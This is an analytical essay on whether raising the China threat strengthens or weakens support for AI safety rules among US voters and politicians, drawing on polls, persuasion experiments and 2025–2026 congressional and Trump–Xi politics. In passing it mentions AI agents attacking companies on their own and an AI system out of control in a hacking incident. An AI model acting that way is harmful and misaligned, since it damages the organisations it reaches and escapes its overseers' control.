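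Many people want both to restrict China's access to technology and to cooperate with it. In the same survey, 56% of Democrats wanted to ban sales of sensitive technology to China and 66% wanted friendly cooperation with it. Those figures add up to 122%, so at least 22% of Democrats must have wanted both. American Compass classed 39% of voters as strong hawks because they called China a rival or an adversary, opposed Chinese investment and would restrict chip sales. Yet 55% of these hawks wanted Trump to seek closer economic cooperation when he met Xi Jinping in May, and only 24% wanted a harder line. These voters don't seem to think that distrusting China rules out bargaining with it, though an economic deal is different from a treaty on superintelligence.

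### Progressives within the Democratic average

All these figures describe Democrats as a whole, while the common assumption is about progressives. Pew, the Chicago Council, AIPI and American Compass published their results by party, without separating progressives or liberals from other Democrats.

A party average can hide large differences within the party. In the Council's figures on limiting the number of Chinese students, 69% of Republicans overall supported limits, but support was 77% among MAGA Republicans and 47% among the others, who made up nearly three in ten Republicans.

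Democrats could be just as divided on export controls. AIPI found in June that 61% of Democrats supported them. That would be the average if a third of Democrats were progressives, and 40% of progressives and about 72% of other Democrats supported the controls. It would also be the average if 61% of each group supported them.

Balara (2025) reports that Fox News asked voters that December to choose between developing AI carefully and moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities of every group chose care, but liberals were more likely to do so than conservatives. Liberals and progressives overlap, but many liberals are ordinary Democrats with no connection to the activist left, so the poll only hints at what progressives think. It also asked about racing China, which progressives have more reason to dislike than a ban on chip sales.

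Views on China differ by age in the same direction as by ideology, but age is a poor proxy for ideology. In the American Compass survey, 39% of Gen Z voters wanted to ban all chip sales to China, compared with 72% of the oldest generation. Younger Democrats are also a little more likely than older ones to call China a partner. But younger Republicans are less hostile to China too, so the age gap may have more to do with growing up with Chinese products and apps than with progressive politics.

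A poll the size of AIPI's in June would be too small to settle the matter even if it asked about ideology. If a third of its Democrats were progressives, there would be fewer than 120 of them, and the margin of error on their results would be about 9 points before weighting. At the same share, the January poll would have included about 320 progressives, enough to bring the margin below 6 points and detect a split as large as the one in the example.

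## Whether mentioning China moves voters toward safety rules or away

The race version of the China-threat argument probably makes voters less willing to limit AI, and the little evidence available suggests it affects Republicans and Democrats about equally. No one knows whether the denial version makes them more willing, because nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests it on its own. Most polls people cite on this question measure something else.

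### What each kind of study can show

A trade-off question can show which goal people put first, but not what the mention of China did to their answers.

In a before-and-after test, pollsters ask people a question, raise the China threat, and then repeat the question. Any change happens within minutes, so it can't be due to the news. But some people may change their answer because they have guessed what the pollster wants, which would exaggerate the effect. Others may stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide it.

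A randomized message test avoids most of these problems if both groups read the same argument for safety rules and only one group's version also mentions China.

### When voters have to choose

In Change Research's March 2025 survey, *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 62% of voters wanted strict rules "to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", while 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even at greater risk. Democrats were the most likely to choose strict rules, but most Republicans also chose them. Preserving America's AI lead over China was a worthwhile goal for 80% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats, so at least 30% of Republicans must have wanted both strict rules and an American lead.

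That trade-off question didn't mention China, but the company added China in an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority still wanted stricter rules, even if America might lose its lead. Swartz says that a majority of Republicans favored the rules in 2025, but says only that more Republicans favored than opposed them in 2026. Perhaps naming China reduced Republican support, but the two questions also differed in other ways and were asked a year apart.

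An even larger majority favored caution in a December 2025 Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully and developing it quickly to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 chose careful development, according to Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025).

Trump's voters were more divided when Politico's *Poll* (2026) described the downside of each choice. Respondents chose between making AI safe and well regulated, even if China developed it faster, and beating China, even if that meant fewer safeguards. Among Trump voters outside the MAGA movement, 54% chose safety. MAGA voters split 42% to 42%.

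| Poll | Cost of choosing safety | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change Research, March 2025 | Slower innovation | 62% to 20% for strict rules |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Less speed to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for care |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Perhaps the lead over China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, May 2026, MAGA Trump voters | China develops AI faster | 42% to 42% |

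Voters could choose the "careful" option in the Fox question without accepting that China would pull ahead, and the word itself is appealing. Politico's question is probably a better guide to how Republicans would answer after hearing both sides of a real debate.

Even the MAGA result doesn't show that mentioning China turned anyone against safety rules, because those voters might have split evenly without hearing about China. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of adults favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That figure isn't directly comparable to the lower ones in polls that name China, because Quinnipiac asked people whether they supported one policy, not which of two they preferred.

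Trade-off polls are good evidence against the claim that voters would sacrifice safety to beat China. They are much weaker evidence on whether advocates should mention China, because doing so could greatly reduce support for safety rules and still leave a majority in favor.

### The test in which support for limits fell

A fall of that kind happened in May 2024 in a before-and-after test on 2,000 registered voters, described in America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024). The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates ran the test with Gingrich360, the company of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich.

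The pollsters first asked whether people preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limit its development. They then told respondents that slowing AI in the United States could lead to China and its Communist Party becoming the world leader, and asked whether rapid development at home or Chinese leadership was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Next they asked how much people trusted the Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI. Finally, they repeated the first question.

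| | Want limits | Want the fastest development | Lead of limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 66% to 50% | 19% to 33% | 47 to 17 points |
| Republicans | 66% to 50% | 19% to 35% | 47 to 15 points |
| Democrats | 64% to 50% | 24% to 36% | 40 to 14 points |
| Independents | 67% to 51% | 14% to 26% | 53 to 25 points |

The lead for limits shrank by 32 points among Republicans and 26 among Democrats. With a little over 700 people in each party, the 6-point difference could be due to chance. Democrats moved nearly as much as Republicans even though fewer of them called Chinese leadership the greater risk (37%, compared with 47% of Republicans). This result counts against using people's starting views to predict how they will respond to an argument.

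Age mattered more than party. Among baby boomers and older voters, the lead for limits fell from 59 points to 22. Among Gen Z voters, it fell only from 21 to 18. The poll had fewer than 300 Gen Z voters, so their exact figures are uncertain, but older voters clearly moved more.

According to the slides, 14% of Americans "changed their opinion" in favor of rapid development. This is a net figure, so more than 14% may have switched to rapid development while others switched away.

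The real effect of a China argument is probably much smaller than the 30-point fall, though the direction is believable. The pollsters asked two questions about the Chinese threat, then said "Now" and repeated a question people had just answered, which strongly hinted at the answer the pollsters expected. The poll also had no comparison group. If the pollsters had instead asked two questions about AI helping terrorists make weapons, support for limits might have risen just as sharply, which would suggest that many voters have no firm view and follow the last thing they heard.

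The test also dates from May 2024, before DeepSeek released R1 and before voters had heard about AI agents attacking companies on their own. Concern about AI has grown since then, which might make people's views harder to change.

Most importantly, the poll tested the race version of the argument. The pollsters said that slowing down at home would help China, and offered speed as the only remedy. They didn't mention selling chips or protecting models from theft. A voter who reacted by wanting to cut off China's chips and keep strict rules at home would have had to answer "limits", just like a voter who didn't react at all. To test the denial version, a poll would have to measure whether mentioning China raised support for export controls, security rules or safety tests.

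America's New Majority Project fairly concluded that the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften support for restrictions on AI development", which helps its own side. It added that still only a minority supported rapid development. Opponents of safety rules therefore have an argument that works on voters in both parties, and safety advocates who tell people a slowdown would help China help their opponents make it.

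### Questions that put China on one side

In some of AIPI's questions, which give voters an argument on each side, China appears in the argument against.

A January 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, described in its *New Polling* as focusing on House districts, asked voters about a bill to reduce the legal liability of AI companies that voluntarily test their models for dangers, including the ability to evade human control. The question included opponents' belief that the bill could slow American AI and "let China get ahead". Voters supported the bill by 58% to 23%, with 58% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans in favor.

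Just before that, voters had considered a bill to require safety tests. Its opponents warned about innovation and government control but not about China, and 77% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans supported it. Support for the liability bill was 19 points lower among Democrats and 17 points lower among Republicans. The China objection can't explain the whole difference, because protecting companies from lawsuits is a different policy and probably a less popular one. But if the objection had been especially persuasive to Republicans, their support would probably have fallen more than Democrats' did.

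AIPI's June question on shared international safety standards also included a warning from opponents about China. Again, every respondent saw the warning, so we can't tell how much it reduced support.

*AIPI Toplines* (2025), an older AI Policy Institute poll from January of that year, comes closer to testing denial. It asked voters twice about mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI companies. The first question included the purpose of the standards, protecting the technology from theft by foreign adversaries, but no arguments. The second included the arguments that supporters wanted to protect vital systems from "foreign adversaries like China" and that opponents considered the rules burdensome.

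| | First question | With China in the argument for and costs in the argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans in favor | 66% | 64% |
| Democrats in favor | 68% | 64% |
| All voters opposed | 9% | 15% |

Naming China didn't sharply raise support among Republicans or sharply lower it among Democrats. But the first question had already mentioned foreign adversaries, so the second mainly added China's name, along with an objection. The objection could have lowered support enough to hide a small gain from naming China.

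The same poll asked whether export controls and security requirements or subsidies and less regulation would be the better way to keep a lead over China. Democrats chose the first by 47% to 22% and Republicans by 45% to 27%. Nearly a third of voters weren't sure. These answers are almost two years old, but they suggest that Republicans who want to stay ahead of China don't necessarily want fewer rules. An advocate who raises the threat and proposes export controls is proposing the approach that more Republicans preferred.

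One-sided questions find higher support but are less informative. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), a February survey for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reminded voters that China relied on American-designed chips to build its AI models, then asked whether the United States should restrict sales; 73% agreed and 10% disagreed. In a May 2026 survey of Republican voters by ARI (2026), 85% supported independent audits to verify that companies' AI systems were secure and posed no major national security risks. These results show that a security case for AI rules can be popular, but not that it is more popular than a case that leaves out national security.

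The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that Republicans were more supportive than Democrats when its June questions concerned security. For example, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported government tests for national security risks, while 72% of each party supported a bill requiring safety tests before release. The security framing may have reduced Democratic support, but the national security question also described tests that the federal government was already arranging with AI companies, and Democrats may have disliked the idea of the Trump administration running them.

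### Randomized tests of China messages

The closest thing to a proper experiment predates ChatGPT. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned Americans to read different short news articles about AI competition with China, or no article. One article said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead and quoted a senior National Security Council official.

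*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Center for the Governance of AI's chapter on this experiment, reports that the article about staying ahead did little to change people's preferences. But an article warning that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war reduced agreement with more spending on military AI by 27%.

The race argument may still be effective. Everyone in the experiment, including those who read no article, had first read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning, so the experiment measured only what the article added to that message. Participants answered questions about military spending and cooperation with China, not about safety rules for American companies, and the chapter doesn't give separate effects for Republicans and Democrats.

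The two tests of the race version produced different results. The 2024 test found a large effect on support for limits but had no comparison group. The 2019 experiment had a comparison group and found almost no effect, but it covered different policies. There is no comparable test of the denial version, and no published result shows separately how Republicans, Democrats and liberals respond when a safety message adds China.

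The best recent evidence on ideology comes from small groups. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts to conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one case for safety rules worked with all four groups. The case began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and then described future catastrophes. It ended with six proposals, including stronger export controls on AI chips.

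The message evidently still appealed to liberals despite mentioning export controls. But the firm didn't test the script without them, so mentioning them may have helped, hurt or made no difference. Export controls were also one item in a long list, which is very different from a campaign built around the Chinese threat.

The conservatives drew different conclusions from their fear of China. They worried more than the liberals did that a foreign country, especially China, would get chips and use them against the United States. Some of the men also raised the race objection, that nothing would make China regulate itself if America did, but most of those men wanted a binding international agreement. Trump had a similar worry but reached a different conclusion.

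The hacking incident changed minds in these groups. In July the script had relied on warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In August Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the incident, which most participants had never heard of, and people stopped dismissing the risks as fearmongering. If this holds up in a larger study, a true story about an AI system out of control may do more to win conservatives over to AI safety than any argument about China.

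*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test with 1,063 people, also found that familiar harms work better than distant ones. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper didn't single out China as a theme, but its results suggest that advocates who avoid the China argument could talk about jobs and children instead of giving abstract warnings about extinction.

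### Do the parties need different arguments?

The case for raising China with conservatives depends on the idea that the two parties need different arguments. Research on moral reframing offers some support for this idea, though the effects are small and one prominent result has failed to replicate. A good deal of evidence also goes against the idea.

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023), the political scientist Alexander Coppock reviewed many survey experiments and found that people who read an argument usually move a little in the direction it recommends. Republicans and Democrats move by similar amounts. The two groups still disagree afterwards because they started in different places. Backlash, in which an argument pushes people the other way, is rare in these studies.

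If China arguments work like the others, they move Republicans and Democrats in the same direction, contrary to the common assumption that they win conservatives and lose progressives. An argument for export controls would win a few voters in each party, and an argument for racing would turn a few in each party against safety rules. The 2024 test fits that pattern.

In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested 48 messages on 24 issues. They told some people that their party's leader, Trump or Biden, opposed the message's position. The leader's position often moved people more than the message did, but it didn't make them noticeably less receptive to the message. This suggests that Republicans who know Trump rejects a slowdown can still respond to a good argument for safety tests,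 even if their overall support is lower.

Ordinary arguments about AI also seem to affect the parties similarly. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, who read arguments for and against several rules. The questionnaire, Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the results for a proposal to test AI programs that make important decisions about people. Republicans and Democrats differed by at most three points in how many found each of the five supporting arguments convincing. Even the argument that AI treats racial minorities, older people and women unfairly, which sounds like a message for progressives, convinced 77% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats.

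Republicans found the arguments against the tests more convincing than Democrats did, by between 4 and 12 points, but in the end 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats favored the tests. The survey also asked about a treaty to ban weapons that fire without human control. One argument against the treaty was that restraint could give enemies an advantage. Majorities found each of the opposing arguments convincing, yet 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats favored the treaty. This offers some reassurance to advocates who fear the race objection, though the argument was about enemies in general, not China. People may also call an argument convincing without changing their minds.

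Research on microtargeting, or choosing messages to suit particular kinds of people, is more favorable to tailoring. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Tappin and colleagues tested advertisements in advance and used the results to decide who saw which one. When all the advertisements were about the same policy, targeting outperformed the alternatives by 70% or more on average. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues they studied, and targeting people by several characteristics worked no better than targeting them by one.

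An effect 70 percent larger than a small one is still small, but it could matter in a close vote. The more important lesson for an AI safety campaign is that these researchers tested the messages first instead of assuming that Republicans would like an advertisement because they already cared about its subject.

Coppock's finding also may not apply to warnings about China. Most arguments in such experiments support one policy, but a warning about China can support two opposite ones, and listeners may draw their own conclusion if the speaker doesn't state one. If an advocate says only that Chinese leadership in AI would be dangerous, a Republican who has heard Trump on the subject might conclude that America should drop its safety rules, while a Democrat might conclude that it should stop selling chips. This partisan asymmetry would not show up in a study of arguments with explicit conclusions.

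### An experiment that would settle it

The experiment needs to separate China from security in general and the denial version from the race version. It also needs to include the opponents' reply, because voters will hear it. Five randomly chosen groups could do this:

| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| 1 | A text unrelated to AI |
| 2 | A case for safety tests and model security that warns about criminals stealing AI models |
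| 3 | The same case, with the Chinese government as the thief |
| 4 | The case in group 2, then the objection that rules would let China get ahead |
| 5 | The case in group 3, then the same objection |

Comparing groups 2 and 3 would show what the denial version adds to an ordinary security argument. Comparing groups 2 and 4 would show how much the race objection reduces support for rules. The comparison between groups 4 and 5 matters most to an advocate. If support for rules is lower in group 5 than in group 4, raising the Chinese threat has made the opponents' reply more effective.

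Afterwards, all participants would rate their support for each of five policies separately: tests for loss of human control, protection of model weights, chip export controls, a slower pace of development, and a safety agreement with China. An argument could easily raise support for export controls and lower it for a slowdown, and averaging the two would hide both changes. The researchers should also measure trust in Chinese Americans and offer people a chance to write to their member of Congress, since that takes more commitment than answering a survey question.

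People should answer the policy questions before they read anything as well as afterward, because knowing where each person started makes the estimates more precise. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a set of large experiments from 2025, used this method with attitude scales from 0 to 100.

Most message tests are too small to compare a message's effect on Republicans with its effect on Democrats. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which human persuasion moved people by 0.097 points on the attitude scale, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.016. The effect is six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. But if half the participants had been Republicans and half Democrats, the standard error of the difference between the parties would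 have been twice as large, about 0.032. A difference half the size of the overall effect would then have been only 1.5 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance.

Suppose that adding China moves Republicans by 0.1 standard deviations more than Democrats. On a policy that 70% of people support, that is between 4 and 5 percentage points. The number of people needed from each party in each group is roughly:

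4 × 2.8² × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

The 4 is there because the calculation compares four averages, one for each party in each of two groups. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 0.5 comes from assuming that people's earlier answers explain half of the variation in their later ones, and the 0.1 is the difference to detect.

Testing five groups in each of two parties would therefore require about 15,700 people. That sample is large but practical, since *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* used 12,988 participants from an online panel. A researcher with a smaller budget could test only groups 2 and 3, which would require about 6,300 people.

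Even then there might be too few progressives. If they made up a third of the Democrats, each group would have about 520 of them, but detecting a fall of 0.1 standard deviations among progressives alone would take nearly 800 per group. The researchers would have to recruit about 270 more progressives for each group. They would also have to define "progressive" in advance, so that they couldn't choose the definition that gave the most interesting result.

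They should contact everyone again two weeks later, since an effect that disappears by then is of little use to a campaign. They should also expect smaller effects outside a survey. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment on chatbots, makes this point about studies that assign people to persuasive conversations. A voter who would read and agree with three paragraphs about Chinese spies in a paid survey may scroll past them on a phone.

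## What politicians conclude from the China threat

Nobody has run that experiment, but politicians have publicly drawn conclusions from the China threat for years. Few in either party have used the threat to argue for testing whether AI might escape human control.

### A warning from inside AI safety

AI safety researchers worried about talk of an AI race long before ChatGPT. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both race rhetoric and an actual race. They warned that people might cut corners on safety and governance, or that conflict might become more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation.

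By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was blunter, writing in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing America to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). According to Transformer, he called the fiction dangerous partly because it could come true. If Beijing decides that Washington is racing for permanent dominance, it has a reason to race too.

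A safety advocate who supports chip controls may claim only that a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe, not that China is racing to superintelligence. But an opponent of safety rules can argue against them from the first claim alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, went much further and recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

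### The case for speed, premise by premise

Written out in full, the opponents' argument goes like this:

1. A Chinese lead in AI would be a catastrophe for the United States.
2. The faster American companies move, the less likely China is to take the lead.
3. Safety rules would slow American companies enough to make a Chinese lead noticeably more likely.
4. That extra danger is greater than any danger the rules would remove.
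5. Therefore, the United States should do without the rules.

The fifth statement follows from the first four. A hawkish safety advocate has already granted the first, so to reject the fifth they have to deny the second, third or fourth.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri argues that developing AI faster can't secure a lasting lead. On a website where users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a mathematics test, the gap fell from 24.3 points to 1.6 in a year. Both gaps narrowed even though private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI.

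These figures probably make the two countries look more evenly matched than they were, because scores bunch together once the best models can answer nearly every question on a test. More importantly, the figures don't help a hawkish advocate much. If American leads disappear within months, American companies can't build up a lead and then use the extra time for safety work. There also isn't much of a case for chip controls, which Abiri doubts too. An advocate could say instead that chip controls protect the lead better than speed does, but a hawk would answer that America should both control chips and move fast.

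Someone defending safety tests would do better to dispute the third premise. Astral Codex Ten estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would slow companies by 1 or 2%. If that means 2% of a year's progress, American companies would lose about a week of a lead that Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic puts at six to nine months. Abiri adds that clear rules can speed companies up, because uncertainty about liability makes them hesitate, though much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation.

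That reply doesn't work for a slowdown. If American companies worked at half speed for a year while Chinese companies kept their pace, the Americans would lose six months, which is their whole lead by Chhabra's lower figure. Anyone who wants the United States to slow down that much on its own has to deny the fourth premise and show that losing control of AI is the greater danger.

Talking up the China threat makes a slowdown harder to justify. Suppose a slowdown would make a Chinese lead 10 percentage points more likely, and a senator thinks losing control of AI would be twice as bad as a Chinese lead. For the senator, the slowdown is worth it if it lowers the chance of losing control by more than 5 points. If an advocate then convinces the senator that a Chinese lead would be just as bad as losing control, the slowdown has to lower that chance by more than 10 points, twice as much as before.

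Chip controls can lower that number. If they lengthen the American lead, the same slowdown might raise the chance of a Chinese lead by only 3 percentage points instead of 10. Amodei's plan relies on this reasoning, which is sound but depends on the controls working and on the senator believing that they work.

The senator's conclusion also depends on how bad an advocate says a Chinese lead would be. The essay *counter considerations on ai arms races* breaks the case for racing into separate claims, the first being that AI could give a superpower a "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, meant an advantage big enough for complete world domination. In his 2024 essay, Amodei described a less extreme advantage, "robust military superiority". An advocate who warns only about Chinese cyberattacks and surveillance gives the senator less reason to gamble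 on speed than one who warns about the end of the free world.

People may accept very large gambles when they fear an enemy enough. Rendall and colleagues quote a strategy paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials in an AI race might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. Schmidt and Wang had both spent years warning Washington about falling behind.

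Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a government with a lead in AI would use it to improve safety. They write that Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would treat an international safety regime as an important goal, but that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. Aschenbrenner also seemed to assume that America could reach superintelligence without China starting a war to prevent it.

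### Republicans: red tape, permits and coal

Republicans mostly cite the China threat when arguing for speed. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and warned that authoritarian regimes were using stolen AI to strengthen their militaries. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws also cited the race with China that year, though the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. In May 2026, Trump reportedly put off an executive order on AI safety because of the race.

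Some of the conclusions have little to do with AI. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, told a House hearing that America was "on the precipice of losing the AI race" because China was building coal-fired power plants, and he wanted more American coal to power data centers. Brett Guthrie, also from Kentucky, argued for quicker permits by comparing how fast the two countries build high-speed rail. According to Mollenkamp, when Guthrie declared an "AI arms race" in January 2026, his committee was considering a bill to let the president waive some environmental requirements for refineries that process minerals used in chips.

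Republicans favored coal and lighter regulation long before they worried about Chinese AI, so the China threat probably gave Barr another reason to support coal rather than changing his mind about it. That is a bad sign for safety advocates who hope the same threat will persuade Republicans to accept rules they don't want.

Safety advocates have a better chance where Republicans already want to restrict China. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, backed a bill in 2026 that would require certain chips to include a way to verify their location, so that officials could tell if smugglers had diverted them. Mast said the bill was about "winning the AI arms race" and that giving China "any capability, any inroad, any advantage" would be nonsensical. Although he talks about AI as a race, his policy is to deny China chips, which safety advocates also want.

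In a report released on November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees expressed alarm that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because they are cheap and easy to customize, according to The Record. The chairmen recommended keeping such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them. Safety advocates might welcome the first recommendation, but the second conflicts with their wish to protect model weights, since anyone can download an open model, including the Chinese military.

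Talk of a race with China may not help Republicans much in elections either. Dan Cassino, who runs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Mollenkamp that it could rally Republicans and make data centers "more palatable". But he said the party had also asked voters to accept higher energy prices for national security during the war with Iran, and that voters mostly "aren't buying that".

### Democrats: Sputnik and jobs

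Democrats use the China threat too. Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, has used the race with China to argue for public investment. In January 2025 he responded to DeepSeek's R1 model by talking about a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the 1957 Soviet satellite that frightened Americans into spending more on science. He had already led a bipartisan group of senators that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research.

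Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, told a hearing in January 2026 that almost everyone seemed to agree that America needs to lead in AI, Mollenkamp reports. He concluded that Trump should stop letting China buy advanced American chips, and he promoted his own bill to restrict those sales.

Party strategists encourage Democrats to sound tough on China, within limits. Third Way, a center-left think tank, polled 1,000 registered voters in May 2026 and found that 69% wanted the government to work with China where the two countries' interests align, instead of trying to stop it at every turn (Sagatelova and Guha, 2026, *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It*). That was more than double the share who said something similar three years earlier. Voters trusted Republicans over Democrats to manage relations with China by only 4 points.

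The memo advises Democrats to be "consistently tough on China" about protecting American jobs and making Beijing trade fairly. Voters were less interested in Taiwan or in human rights in China, which they ranked near the bottom of their concerns. The memo doesn't discuss AI, but it found that cyberattacks were among voters' biggest worries about China. People in Third Way's focus groups thought of these as attacks on power grids, banks and wireless networks, not as espionage. A Democrat who wants AI companies to guard their models could probably talk more about blackouts and less about spies, which would also carry less risk for Chinese Americans.

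Third Way based this advice on a poll and didn't test whether a tougher line on China would make anyone trust Democrats more.

### The dispute over chip sales

Many Democrats have been more hawkish than Trump on chip exports to China. In April 2025 his administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, then allowed it that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would let China buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, with the government taking 25%.

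Both sides of the debate over chip exports say their policy would beat China. Stephan Lang, a former American diplomat, told Mollenkamp the choice was between stopping China from developing technologies and getting it to depend on American ones. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips was better than pushing China to make its own. Meeks said that the administration had used export controls "as a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations" and was undermining national security.

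Congress has voted on several limits:

| Date | What members voted on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Senate defense bill that made chipmakers serve American customers before China | 77 to 20 |
| January 2026 | House bill to extend export controls to chips that Chinese users rent remotely | 369 to 22 |
| January 2026 | Mast's bill to let Congress block chip sales, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee | 42 to 2, with one member voting present |

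The Senate vote is weak evidence of senators' views on chips, because the provision was a small part of an enormous bill, and negotiators dropped it from the final version that December. The committee vote is the best evidence. Most members of both parties supported Mast's bill even though Sacks opposed it, so Republicans were willing to defy the White House to deny technology to China. Democrats could have been voting against Trump as much as against China, but a Democratic president introduced the controls, so their position isn't new.

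These votes are good evidence that the denial version has bipartisan support in Congress. But none of them required a member to accept a safety rule for American AI companies, so they don't show whether a Republican who votes to keep chips from China would also vote to test American models.

The White House later moved partway toward Congress's position. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Amodei had asked for something similar in September. But the decision came during a scandal at Nvidia, so it's hard to say how much the hawks' arguments influenced it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy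 with a license, though Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

### Trump's talks with Xi

The Trump administration promised to win the AI race, but it has also been negotiating with China. When Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September 2026, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump seemed more interested in a new name for the technology, according to ABC News' *Trump-Xi takeaways* (2026), and wrote afterward that Xi "seemed to like" calling it "SUPER INTELLIGENCE". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November.

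The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Joe Biden and Xi had reached a similar but narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024.

The talks help safety advocates answer one Republican objection but not another. It is harder for Republicans to call AI agreements with the Communist Party naive now that Trump has made one. Advocates can present a safety agreement as an extension of his, which should matter to the many Republicans who trust him on China.

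But the agreement on military decisions doesn't slow any AI company down. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He evidently saw no contradiction between negotiating with China over weapons and racing it in everything else. Politicians can make many such agreements and still argue for speed.

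The talks also make it more awkward to call China an enemy. *Xi's visit met with Republican criticism* (Talcott and Mueller, 2026) quotes a person close to the White House, who said it would be "weird" for Trump to lavish praise on Xi while calling China "our biggest adversary". Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, suggested in a speech that Trump shouldn't be hosting Xi, and four other Republican senators wrote to express concern about Taiwan.

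Other Republicans followed Trump. Senator Steve Daines of Montana praised the two leaders for working constructively but added that "we cannot take lightly what China is doing right now in this AI race". He thought America was ahead in model capabilities but behind in adoption. Chip controls and model security don't solve an adoption problem, so a senator might reasonably conclude that American businesses need to adopt AI more widely and quickly.

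Democrats attacked the summit from a hawkish position. IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) quotes Ron Wyden of Oregon accusing Trump of "giving away the store to China" on trade. Jeff Merkley, also of Oregon, criticized Republican senators for blocking a bipartisan resolution against China's intimidation of critics abroad while Xi was in the country. A Republican senator who wants to stay close to Trump now has some reason to go easy on China, so an advocate can't assume that every Republican will welcome a hawkish message. Wicker probably would welcome one, but Daines might prefer to hear about American leadership.

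### Republicans with other reasons

Some Republicans support AI rules for reasons that have little to do with China. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the Senate effort to remove the ban on state AI laws, wanted to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had already asked Congress to drop the ban because it would take away their states' power to protect their citizens.

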